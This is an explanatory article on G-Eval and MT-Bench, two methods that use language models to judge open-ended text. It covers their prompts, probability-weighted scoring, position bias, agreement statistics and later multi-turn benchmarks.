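# G-Eval and MT-Bench: using language models to judge open-ended text

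## Why open-ended text is hard to score

G-Eval and MT-Bench are methods for evaluating text that has no single right answer, such as a summary, a story or a chatbot's reply. Both use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the judge. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft described a way to score one text at a time against a written criterion such as coherence. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at UC Berkeley, introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and used it mainly to compare two assistants' answers.

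One MT-Bench question asks for "an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii" that covers cultural experiences and must-see attractions. One assistant might describe a family learning hula in Honolulu, while another writes as a lone hiker crossing a lava field at dawn. Both posts could be good without sharing a single phrase. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic question against a key, but nobody can write such a key for the travel post, because any reference answer would be just one of many good posts.

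### Matching against a reference

For years researchers scored generated text by its overlap with a reference text, usually one that a person had written. The two best-known overlap metrics are BLEU, which began in machine translation, and ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries. BLEU measures the proportion of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions into one score and lowers that score if the generated text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the generated text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

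Suppose the reference post contains "The hula dancers told the story of the island." An assistant that writes "Through chant and movement, performers recounted Hawaiian history" conveys much the same meaning but matches none of the words. An assistant that writes "The hula dancers told the story of the airport" changes the meaning but matches eight of the nine words and seven of the eight adjacent word pairs.

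Papineni (2002), describing BLEU, acknowledged that a translation has "no single gold standard". But the source sentence fixes the meaning, so good translations tend to resemble one another, and BLEU can use several references to allow for variation. A travel post has no source text to fix its meaning. Overlap metrics work poorly even on news summaries, which do have a source article. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, Liu and colleagues report average correlations between ROUGE and the human ratings of only 0.165 to 0.205, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* that ROUGE can do very well on datasets whose creation depended heavily on the reference, because similarity to the reference then strongly predicts the human ratings.

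Newer evidence also supports overlap metrics. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, and had language models write the references. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the users' preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and 77.6% for a large reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score answers). Word overlap therefore carries information about quality, even for chatbot answers, but how much depends heavily on which model writes the references. With a single reference from a small, weak model, BLEU's figure fell to 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. The strong result needs a capable language model to answer every prompt first, so it may be simpler to have that model judge the answers directly.

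### People and language models as raters

People can score the text instead, but this is slow and expensive. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine-written text, paid writing experts $10 for each batch of nine scores. At that rate, two expert scores for every answer that ten assistants give to 80 questions would cost about $1,800. A developer would pay part of that again for each new version of a model.

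Human raters also disagree with each other. The *RAVEL* experts were fairly consistent, but Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of human-written and machine-written summaries in which annotators agreed barely more than by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from poor rating. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text's form rather than its content. Some of it is probably taste. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats expert disagreement about creative work as a lasting feature of the task. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that only about half of the papers with more than one annotator report how much the annotators agreed, so readers often cannot tell.

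An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. The prompt contains the task, the text or texts, and instructions on what to look for. The model replies with a score or a choice, often with an explanation, and needs no reference text. Zheng and colleagues argued that this could work because developers often train chat models on human preferences, so the models may already have learned much of what people like. The practice spread quickly. Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used human raters on longer texts, and found that half also used an LLM judge.

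### One text at a time, or two side by side

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one text at a time on a fixed scale. It might give the family's Hawaii post 4 out of 5 for engagement, then give the hiker's post the same score in a separate prompt. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both posts together and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pointwise scoring is easy to extend, since a new assistant needs only one new score per question. It also gives a rough idea of absolute quality, which a comparison cannot do because the winner of a pair may still be a bad text. However, two texts that both earn a 4 may differ in ways that a reader would notice at once. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes.

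Pairwise comparison makes the judge focus on the difference between two answers, but the number of pairs per question grows quickly, from 15 with six assistants to 190 with 20. The order of the answers in the prompt can also affect the judgment, even though it has nothing to do with quality.

Format matters when researchers test a judge against people, because the judge and the people may not be doing the same task. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that SummEval's annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had LLM judges rate the same summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100.

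### Measuring correlation and agreement

Testing an evaluation method against human ratings is called meta-evaluation. For pointwise scores, it usually relies on rank correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the texts. If people score four posts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 5 and 4, the judge's order matches theirs except that the top two are swapped.

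Spearman's correlation is calculated from the difference between each text's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a correlation of 0.80. Kendall's correlation is based on whether people and the judge order each pair of texts the same way. Four posts make six pairs, and the two orderings agree on five and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Both measures run from −1, for exactly reversed order, to 1. They usually give different numbers for the same data, so a Spearman figure from one paper should not be compared with a Kendall figure from another. Pearson's correlation, also used in this literature, measures how close the scores themselves, rather than their ranks, come to a straight-line relation.

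A judge's correlation with human scores also depends on how the texts are grouped. Wang and colleagues distinguish a sample-level correlation, which compares scores for different systems' summaries of each article and then averages over articles, from a dataset-level correlation, which pools every summary of every article. The pooled figure partly reflects differences between articles. If court reports are harder to summarise than football reports, for example, a judge could achieve a high dataset-level correlation by giving their summaries lower scores, even if it were poor at telling apart two summaries of the same report.

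Correlation doesn't measure whether a judge gives the same scores as people. A judge that marks every text exactly one point below the human score still has a perfect correlation with human scores. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test of agreement.

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If a judge and a person pick the same winner in 80 pairs out of 100, their raw agreement is 80%. The trouble is that two raters will agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

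kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from how often each rater uses each verdict. If both choose A half the time and B half the time, they would both say A on 25% of items by luck and both say B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. If both choose A 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The same 80% raw agreement then means something quite different:

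| 100 comparisons | Both say A | Both say B | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally common | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Each rater says A 90% of the time | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The bottom row shows why the number is negative. Each rater chose B ten times, but they never chose it for the same pair. They agreed only on the verdict that both gave nearly every time.

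Published figures fall at both ends of this range. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, close to the values in the top row of the table. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their instructions, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and about −0.01 on another. The second kind was rare, so nearly every verdict was "no violation" and a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa to about zero.

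MT-Bench itself falls in between. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on it, and the one with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. These imply chance agreement of about 0.69, so the verdicts were far from evenly split. The paper attributes the gap between the two figures to balanced labels, but under the kappa formula, balanced labels lower chance agreement. On lopsided data, a low kappa and high raw agreement are therefore both weak evidence of a judge's quality. A reader needs both numbers, and preferably the count of each verdict too.

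### Reliability and validity

A judge can also be perfectly consistent and useless. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it sees the two Hawaii posts in the same order. Its test-retest reliability, meaning how far it repeats its own verdicts, is perfect, even though its verdict depends only on which post comes first. Its kappa is zero, however, because its observed agreement with any human rater equals its chance agreement. Real models can show a similar bias. When Zheng and colleagues gave the 2023 model Claude-v1 pairs of very similar answers, it favoured whichever came first in 75% of cases.

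The always-first judge lacks validity, which is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Drawing on measurement theory in the social sciences, Chehbouni and colleagues link low reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one run to the next, and low validity to systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time. Repeating the test will not reveal systematic error.

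Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test this experimentally. A valid judge should change its verdict when, and only when, an edit alters the quality being judged. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the substance, for instance by turning a result "in this basin" into one "in all basins". With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same after about 94% of the harmless edits but changed after only 32% of the edits that should have changed them. The experiment covers one narrow quality, and judges may do better on others, but it shows that a judge's stability does not indicate whether it notices changes that matter.

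Most studies of LLM judges argue that the scores are valid by showing that they track human ratings, which measurement theorists call convergent validity. This argument depends on the quality of the human ratings, and scores can track them for the wrong reason. For example, Chen and colleagues built a simple predictor that uses only the surface form of two answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench.

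## How G-Eval turns a written criterion into a score

G-Eval scores one quality at a time, using a definition that a person writes in ordinary words. Liu and colleagues used it to rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt and score for each.

### Building the prompt

The prompt opens with a description of the task, which is to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. The description also includes an instruction to keep "this document open while reviewing", which suits a human annotator better than a model.

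The prompt then defines the criterion, coherence, as "the collective quality of all sentences", scored from 1 to 5. The rest of the definition comes from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations of automatic summaries that began in 2001. A summary should be well organised and "should not just be a heap of related information". The prompt doesn't describe what a 2 or a 4 looks like, so the model has no guidance on how disorganised a summary must be to score a 2. The prompt for rating how engaging a chatbot's reply is, by contrast, describes each of its three possible scores.

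A person writes those two parts, and the language model writes the evaluation steps that follow. Liu and colleagues put the line "Evaluation Steps:" under the criterion and let the model continue. It produced three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, checking whether it covers the key points and presents them in a clear and logical order.
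3. Assign a coherence score from 1 to 5.

The model wrote these steps without seeing any article or summary. The researchers then used the same steps in the prompt for every summary. The article, the summary and a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" come after the steps. The form has one blank, for coherence, which the model fills in with a number.

Liu and colleagues call the steps "auto chain-of-thought", a confusing name because chain-of-thought usually means that a model writes out its reasoning about a particular problem before answering it. G-Eval's steps are general instructions, and the form leaves no room for reasoning about a particular summary, so the model doesn't write down any comparison it makes between the summary and the article. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested generated steps and written reasoning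 separately. They also remarked that the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

The coherence steps add a requirement to the criterion, which may not be an improvement. The criterion is about structure, but step 2 also has the model check whether the summary covers the article's key points. That is closer to relevance, which SummEval's annotators rated separately. A well-organised summary that omits the main event could therefore lose marks for coherence. Generated steps are worth reading before relying on them.

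Some of the other prompts are less tidy. The steps for rating engagingness end with a request for a brief explanation, which conflicts with the form's "scores ONLY" instruction. The prompt for detecting unsupported claims has no evaluation steps or numerical scale, only a question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. Chiang and Lee found a more serious problem in the fluency prompt that Liu and colleagues released. It used a scale of 1 to 3, while SummEval's annotators had used 1 to 5 and a quite different definition of fluency. When Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT analyse each summary before rating it, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation between its ratings and the human ones, probably because the model followed the wrong definition. They also could not reproduce the published correlations from the released code and GPT-4 responses. Although the method is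 clear enough, it is uncertain exactly which prompts produced some of the original results.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a digit. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. When it reaches the blank on the form, most of the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5.

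Liu and colleagues saw two problems with simply using the digit the model writes as the score. On some tasks one number dominates, often the 3 on a five-point scale, so the scores hardly vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. The models also tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, which make 120 pairs. With only five possible scores, at least 18 of those pairs must tie. If the judge gives ten of the summaries a 3, those ten alone produce 45 ties.

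G-Eval therefore uses the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is each possible score, p(s) is the probability that the model gives it, and Σ means adding up the results. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a football story. The article says that Andros Townsend came on as a late substitute, but the summary says that Paul Merson did. This summary gets 2.59 for coherence. Suppose the probabilities behind that score were those for summary A below, and that a second summary of the same article, B, received slightly different ones:

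| Summary | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.59 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.80 |

For A, the sum is 0.05 + 0.90 + 1.14 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 2.59. Both summaries would get a 2 if the judge wrote only its most likely score. B has the higher expected score, mainly because the judge gives it a 24% chance of a 4 or 5, compared with 12% for A.

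The five probabilities need to add up to 1, but a model may put some probability on other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. If the digits held only 90% of the total, A's sum would drop to 2.33 even though its coherence hadn't changed. Dividing the sum by 0.90 corrects this.

An average also hides how uncertain the judge is. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce an expected score of 3. The extra decimals are useful only if a slightly higher probability of a 4 goes with better writing. On SummEval, using the expected score brought GPT-4's scores only slightly closer to the human ratings.

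### GPTScore and the probability of the text itself

GPTScore, a method from earlier in 2023 that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, also relies on a model's probabilities but never asks for a rating. It gives the model an instruction, such as to write a coherent summary of an article, and measures how likely the model would be to write an existing summary. The score is the average log probability of the summary's tokens. A three-token text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would score about −1.54 using natural logarithms, and a text with a score closer to zero would rank higher.

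Scoring a text by its probability assumes that a model assigns higher probability to good text than to bad text. This is reasonable for grammar, since ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable. It is less convincing for a travel post, where an original image may be less probable than a cliché. G-Eval instead uses the probabilities of the possible scores, so an unusual phrase does not automatically lower the score, though the judge can still mark it down.

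GPTScore also needs a model that reports probabilities for text it did not generate. G-Eval needs probabilities only for the token that gives the model's score, but the strongest model of the time did not report even those.

### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Liu and colleagues could get token probabilities from the version of GPT-3.5 they used, but not from GPT-4. So they had GPT-4 score each summary 20 times and estimated each score's probability as the share of replies that gave it. This amounts to averaging the 20 scores. If summary A received one 1, nine 2s, eight 3s and two 4s, its estimated score would be 2.55.

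The replies have to vary for this to work, so Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1. At that setting the model picks each score about as often as its probability implies. At 0 it nearly always gives its most likely score, so 20 replies provide little more information than one. Users often prefer a low temperature because they want a judge to give the same verdict each time. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies in which judges did so more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

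Chiang and Lee ran G-Eval with ChatGPT at temperatures of 1 and 0.3. The correlation with human ratings was lower at 0.3 on all four SummEval criteria, falling from 0.450 to 0.356 for coherence. The runs at 0.3 used five samples per summary instead of 20, so temperature may not explain the whole drop.

Twenty samples are also too few to separate two similar summaries reliably. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. It depends on the variance, a measure of how spread out the individual scores are, which is about 0.66 for A and 0.84 for B. With 20 samples each, the standard error of the gap between them is:

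√(0.66/20 + 0.84/20) ≈ 0.27

The true gap is only 0.21. In about one run in five, A would score higher than B even though the model's probabilities favour B, and in about one in 20 the two summaries would tie. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take nearly 140 samples for each summary.

Sampling error matters less when researchers average over many texts. If two summarisation systems differed by 0.21 in the same way on each of 100 articles, the standard error from sampling would shrink to about 0.03. Chiang and Lee found that G-Eval's results changed little with the number of samples, provided there were at least five. That fits the calculation, because they measured correlations across 1,600 summaries, many much further apart in quality than A and B. Sampling error is still a problem when judging one text or choosing between two.

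### Judges that hide their probabilities

Only some providers now return the token probabilities needed to apply the formula directly. According to Galileo's *G-Eval Explained for Chain-of-Thought LLM Evaluation*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Google Gemini return probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic's Claude returns none. Providers report the probabilities as logarithms, so a value of −0.80 corresponds to a probability of about 0.45. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* suggests that a program can also use them to send a case to a person when the top two options are nearly level. Summary A, with a probability of 0.45 for a score of 2 and 0.38 for a score of 3, might be one such case.

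Someone whose preferred judge doesn't return its probabilities can switch to another model, sample repeatedly, or accept a single whole-number score. Switching may mean giving up a better judge. Repeated sampling takes more computation, and Galileo warns that it can be too slow for checks before a software release or on live traffic. A single score takes little computation but brings back the ties the formula was meant to remove.

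Evaluation tools differ in how they handle missing probabilities. Kiln, an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI systems, stops with an error if its G-Eval mode receives none. It has a separate mode that uses the judge's score as written. DeepEval, also open-source, has been less strict. Its developer, Confident AI, wrote in its 2025 documentation that the tool weighted scores automatically "unless you're using a custom model". A user who chose a custom model as the judge could therefore get a score labelled G-Eval that wasn't calculated with the G-Eval formula.

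### What current tools call G-Eval

DeepEval alone runs more than 10 million G-Eval evaluations a day, according to its documentation. Other open-source tools, including Opik and promptfoo, offer their own versions. All of them let users write a criterion in plain language, but they differ from the paper and from each other:

| Tool | Default judge | What the judge writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
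| Opik | gpt-5-nano | A score | 0–10, weighted by probability and rescaled to 0–1 |
| DeepEval | gpt-5.4 | A score and a reason | 0–1, with a default pass mark of 0.5 |
| promptfoo | gpt-4.1 | An analysis of the text and a score | 0–1, with a default pass mark of 0.7 |
| Kiln | Chosen by the user | An analysis of the text, then a score | 1–5 or pass/fail, weighted by probability |

Opik's version of G-Eval is the closest to the original. Its April 2026 documentation includes a scoring prompt ending in "NO TEXT, ONLY SCORE". The default judge was gpt-4o then and gpt-5-nano by August, so a team that relied on the default could see different scores for the same texts. Liu and colleagues had warned in 2023 that model updates could make results inconsistent.

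Some models split numbers into single digits, so on a 0–10 scale a reply of 10 begins with the same token as a reply of 1. A program that reads only the probabilities for that first token cannot tell a 1 from a 10.

Tools also differ in where the evaluation steps come from. If a DeepEval user supplies only a criterion, the tool writes new steps on every run, which is the usual reason for inconsistent scores according to DeepEval's documentation. The documentation recommends starting with a short criterion, inspecting the generated steps and then keeping them the same across runs, which is close to what the paper did. Users can also write the steps themselves and describe what different score ranges mean. Confident AI's documentation claims that scores can vary by only 0.02 either way over ten or more runs, but adds that this requires a carefully written evaluation.

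Some uses of G-Eval differ greatly from scoring a summary without a reference. DeepEval's most popular G-Eval metric checks whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with an expected answer that the user provides. DeepEval can also score a whole conversation or the record of an AI agent's actions, including its use of other software. *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* describes a version published by Microsoft that has more general prompts for texts other than news.

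The biggest departure is reasoning before the verdict, which both promptfoo and Kiln use. Kiln tells the judge to think step by step about the particular output, following the evaluation steps, and only then reads the probabilities of the score. This changes what the formula measures, because those probabilities now depend on the analysis the judge happened to write. *G-VEval* (2024), an adaptation of the method for image and video captions, sets out the calculation:

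expected score = Σ p(R) × (expected score after analysis R)

Suppose the judge's analysis of a summary focuses on a confusing transition half the time, giving an expected score of 2.1, and overlooks it the other half, giving 3.1. The overall expected score is 2.6, but a single run gives either 2.1 or 3.1. *G-VEval* points out that one run is a good approximation if the score barely changes between analyses, and reports that this held in its experiments with GPT-4o. For a different task or judge, users would have to check by running the same text several times.

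The judge's analysis can also determine the score before the judge fills in the form. If the analysis concludes that the summary deserves a 2, nearly all the probability will fall on 2, and the weighted average will again be close to a whole number. Sampling several complete replies and averaging their scores avoids this, because the average reflects the variation between analyses as well as any doubt that remains after each one.

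## How MT-Bench compares two conversations

G-Eval has a language model score a text on one defined quality. MT-Bench can also grade one answer at a time, but in its pairwise mode the judge compares two assistants' answers and decides which is better overall, first for an opening question and then for a follow-up.

### The 80 questions

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. They picked these categories after studying what people typed into Chatbot Arena, according to *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran the site.

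The follow-up to the Hawaii question is "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." In one mathematics question, the first turn is to find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the second is to find an x for which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, an assistant that got the first turn right already has the answer to the second.

Each assistant answers the follow-up with its own first answer still in the conversation, so a mistake in the first turn can carry over into the second. For example, one follow-up asks for x such that f(x) = 0, and an assistant that miscalculated f(2) in the first turn won't have the hint that x = 2 is a solution.

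### Three ways to judge an answer

In pairwise mode, the prompt instructs the model to act as "an impartial judge" and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The prompt lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short comparison of the two answers, then gives a verdict of A, B or C, where C means a tie.

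The prompt doesn't define the six factors or rank them. If the family's Hawaii post is more accurate and the hiker's is more creative, the verdict depends on how the judge weighs accuracy against creativity. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that combining these qualities into one verdict is a limitation.

The prompt also includes warnings against being influenced by the order or length of the answers and against favouring certain assistant names. The warning about length is hard to follow because "level of detail" is one of the six factors, and more detailed answers are usually longer. The warning about order did not remove position bias, so the researchers also swap the answers, as described below.

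Single-answer grading uses the same six factors but shows the judge only one assistant's answer. The judge writes a short explanation and then a grade from 1 to 10. Like G-Eval's coherence prompt, the grading prompt doesn't describe what would earn a middling grade.

Reference-guided grading adds a solution to either of these prompts. Zheng and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions. The judge model first solves the problem without seeing the assistants' answers, and its solution then goes into the judging prompt as the reference answer. For these questions, the judge is prompted to assess correctness and helpfulness instead of the six factors. In the released judging code, only the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, 30 of the 80, use references. The judge grades the other 50 without a reference answer.

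### Showing the judge two turns

The judge gives two verdicts per question, one for each turn. The first requires only the opening question and the two answers, while the second also requires each assistant's earlier answer.

Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4 sometimes confused one assistant's earlier answer with the other's. One question asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and the follow-up asked for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A wrote a plan for the second artwork on its list, Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. Assistant B wrote one for the *Mona Lisa*, which was second on its own list. Although A had done what the user asked, GPT-4 took the *Mona Lisa* to be the second example for both assistants and chose B as the winner for answering the request more directly.

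To address this, the researchers put both full conversations in one prompt, A's first and then B's, so that each plan appears under the list it refers to. They say this greatly reduced the problem, but they illustrate it with a single case and give no error rate for either layout.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also says the new prompt asks the judge to focus on the second question. The pairwise prompt in its appendix doesn't contain that instruction, although the reference-guided grading prompt does. Without the instruction, a judge might prefer an assistant's second answer partly because its first answer was better.

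### Judging in both orders

To deal with position bias, Zheng and colleagues run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. An assistant wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Here is how that might work for the two Hawaii posts:

| Turn | Verdict with the family's post as A | Verdict with the hiker's post as A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: write the post | A (family) | A (hiker) | Tie |
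| Second: start every sentence with A | A (family) | B (family) | Family wins |

In the first turn, the judge picked whichever post came first, so its two verdicts contradict each other and the result is a tie. In the second turn, suppose two sentences in the hiker's rewrite start with the wrong letter. The judge prefers the family's version in both orders, so that version wins. If a version wins in one order and ties in the other, the result is also a tie.

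This rule is still in use. AG2, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an LLM judge that counts a win only when both orders agree. The rule stops position bias from creating false wins by turning them into ties, but some of those ties may hide a real difference in quality. A judge that always picked the first answer would declare every pair a tie. The claim in AG2's documentation that the rule "cancels position bias" is therefore slightly too strong.

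Zheng and colleagues mention an alternative that requires fewer judgments, which is to judge each pair once and assign the positions at random. The order may make any single verdict wrong, but over many questions the bias favors each assistant about equally often. This suits comparing two assistants over a large set of questions, but is less suitable for deciding which of two particular posts is better.

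### From verdicts to win rates

A pair of assistants receives 160 verdicts, one for each turn of the 80 questions. Suppose the family's assistant has 72 wins, 48 ties and 40 losses. Its win rate depends on how the researcher treats the ties:

- Leaving them out gives 72 / 112, or 64%.
- Counting each as half a win gives 96 / 160, or 60%.
- Counting them as comparisons it didn't win gives 72 / 160, or 45%.

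When comparing more than two assistants, Zheng and colleagues average each one's win rates against all the others. They say that the figures can include or exclude ties, so readers have to check which applies. On reasoning questions, they report an average win rate of 49.3% for GPT-4, which they describe as significantly better than the other models. If ties were excluded or counted as half a win for each side, the six models' rates would average exactly 50%, and the best model could not fall below that. The figure therefore probably counts ties as comparisons that GPT-4 didn't win.

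An average win rate also depends on the opponents. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar averages in coding, at 56.3% and 55.0%, even though GPT-4 was clearly better when the judge compared the two directly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to both models failing some of the hard questions. Both averages also include wins against much weaker models, which do little to show which of the two is stronger.

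Full pairwise comparison takes 320 judge calls for every pair of models, because each of the 80 questions has two turns and each turn is judged in both orders. Six models need 4,800 calls, and 20 models need 60,800. LMSYS's *llm judge*, the guide to the released software, also describes comparing every model with one baseline model, which needs fewer calls. But its recommended default is single-answer grading, which takes only 160 calls per model.

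### The published score

A model's "MT-Bench score" usually means the average of 160 single-answer grades, each from 1 to 10, and doesn't come from comparisons. Unlike G-Eval, which weights each possible grade by its probability, MT-Bench uses the grade the judge writes.

LMSYS published these averages in June 2023:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |
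| GPT-3.5 | 8.08 | 7.81 | 7.94 |
| Claude-v1 | 8.15 | 7.65 | 7.90 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.81 | 5.96 | 6.39 |
| WizardLM-13B | 7.12 | 5.59 | 6.35 |

The gap of 0.04 between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 is about six points across all 160 grades. If the judge had given GPT-3.5 a 3 instead of a 10 for one answer, Claude-v1 would have scored higher overall. Users of Chatbot Arena at the time preferred Claude-v1.

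Models with almost the same overall score can also perform differently in each turn. WizardLM-13B and Vicuna-13B, two small open models, scored almost the same overall, but WizardLM-13B was better on opening questions and worse on follow-ups. LMSYS noted that open models' scores dropped sharply in the second turn, while those of the strongest commercial models held steady. The open models may be worse at conversation, but the follow-ups are also different tasks from the opening questions, and often awkward ones, so the drop could partly reflect harder questions. Separating the two explanations would require giving models the same task both in a single message and over several.

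### What two scripted turns leave out

The user's second message is the same whatever the assistant wrote in the first turn. If an assistant asked which Hawaiian island the user had visited, the next message would still be an instruction to rewrite the previous response. MT-Bench therefore can't test whether an assistant asks useful questions or adapts to the reply. It also can't test whether the assistant remembers a detail from 40 messages ago. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated users, criticises MT-Bench and its variants for using pre-written user messages, which lead to unnatural, shallow conversations.

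Laban and Hayashi (2025) argue in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that length isn't the only problem with conversations like MT-Bench's. They call these conversations episodic, meaning that each turn sets a subtask that a judge can evaluate in isolation. Real users often start with an incomplete request and fill in the details later. To imitate this, the researchers split existing requests into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some of them melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

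Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models averaged about 90% when they received the whole request at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The tasks were the same, so harder questions can't explain the drop. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so MT-Bench has another weakness besides its length. Its follow-ups are complete requests and rarely force an assistant to revise what it thought the user wanted.

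MT-Bench has also become too easy. GPT-4 already scored within about a point of the maximum in 2023. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now score above 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Pairwise comparison is less affected by this ceiling because it doesn't use a scale.

### Longer conversations

Some later benchmarks added turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes MT-Bench++, which extends the conversations from two turns to eight. Other benchmarks also changed who writes the earlier turns.

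For *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate dialogues and human annotators screen them. The resulting 1,388 dialogues contain 4,208 turns and are divided into 13 tasks. One task tests whether an assistant sticks to a correct answer when the user wrongly objects, and another tests whether it asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Before each turn, the tested model receives a fixed history containing good answers instead of its own earlier ones.

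A fixed history makes the comparison fairer because every model faces the same situation, but it can also inflate a model's scores. Bai and colleagues tested a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two tasks with each kind of history. With the fixed history, its scores rose from turn to turn because it could copy the style and format of the good answers. With its own history, as in real use, its scores gradually fell as its errors built up.

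*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) also used fixed histories, with 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, then later asks for dessert recipes without mentioning the allergy again. Of six leading models at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 41.4% of the cases. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of the six models had failed. They found no clear link between the number of turns and performance, which fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that even two turns can be hard.

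*Hy-MultiTurn* goes further, with 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Ye and colleagues based its six task types on real chatbot failures. In one task, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of unrelated messages later, asks for easy flowers to keep at home. The assistant fails if it recommends lilies, which are toxic to cats.

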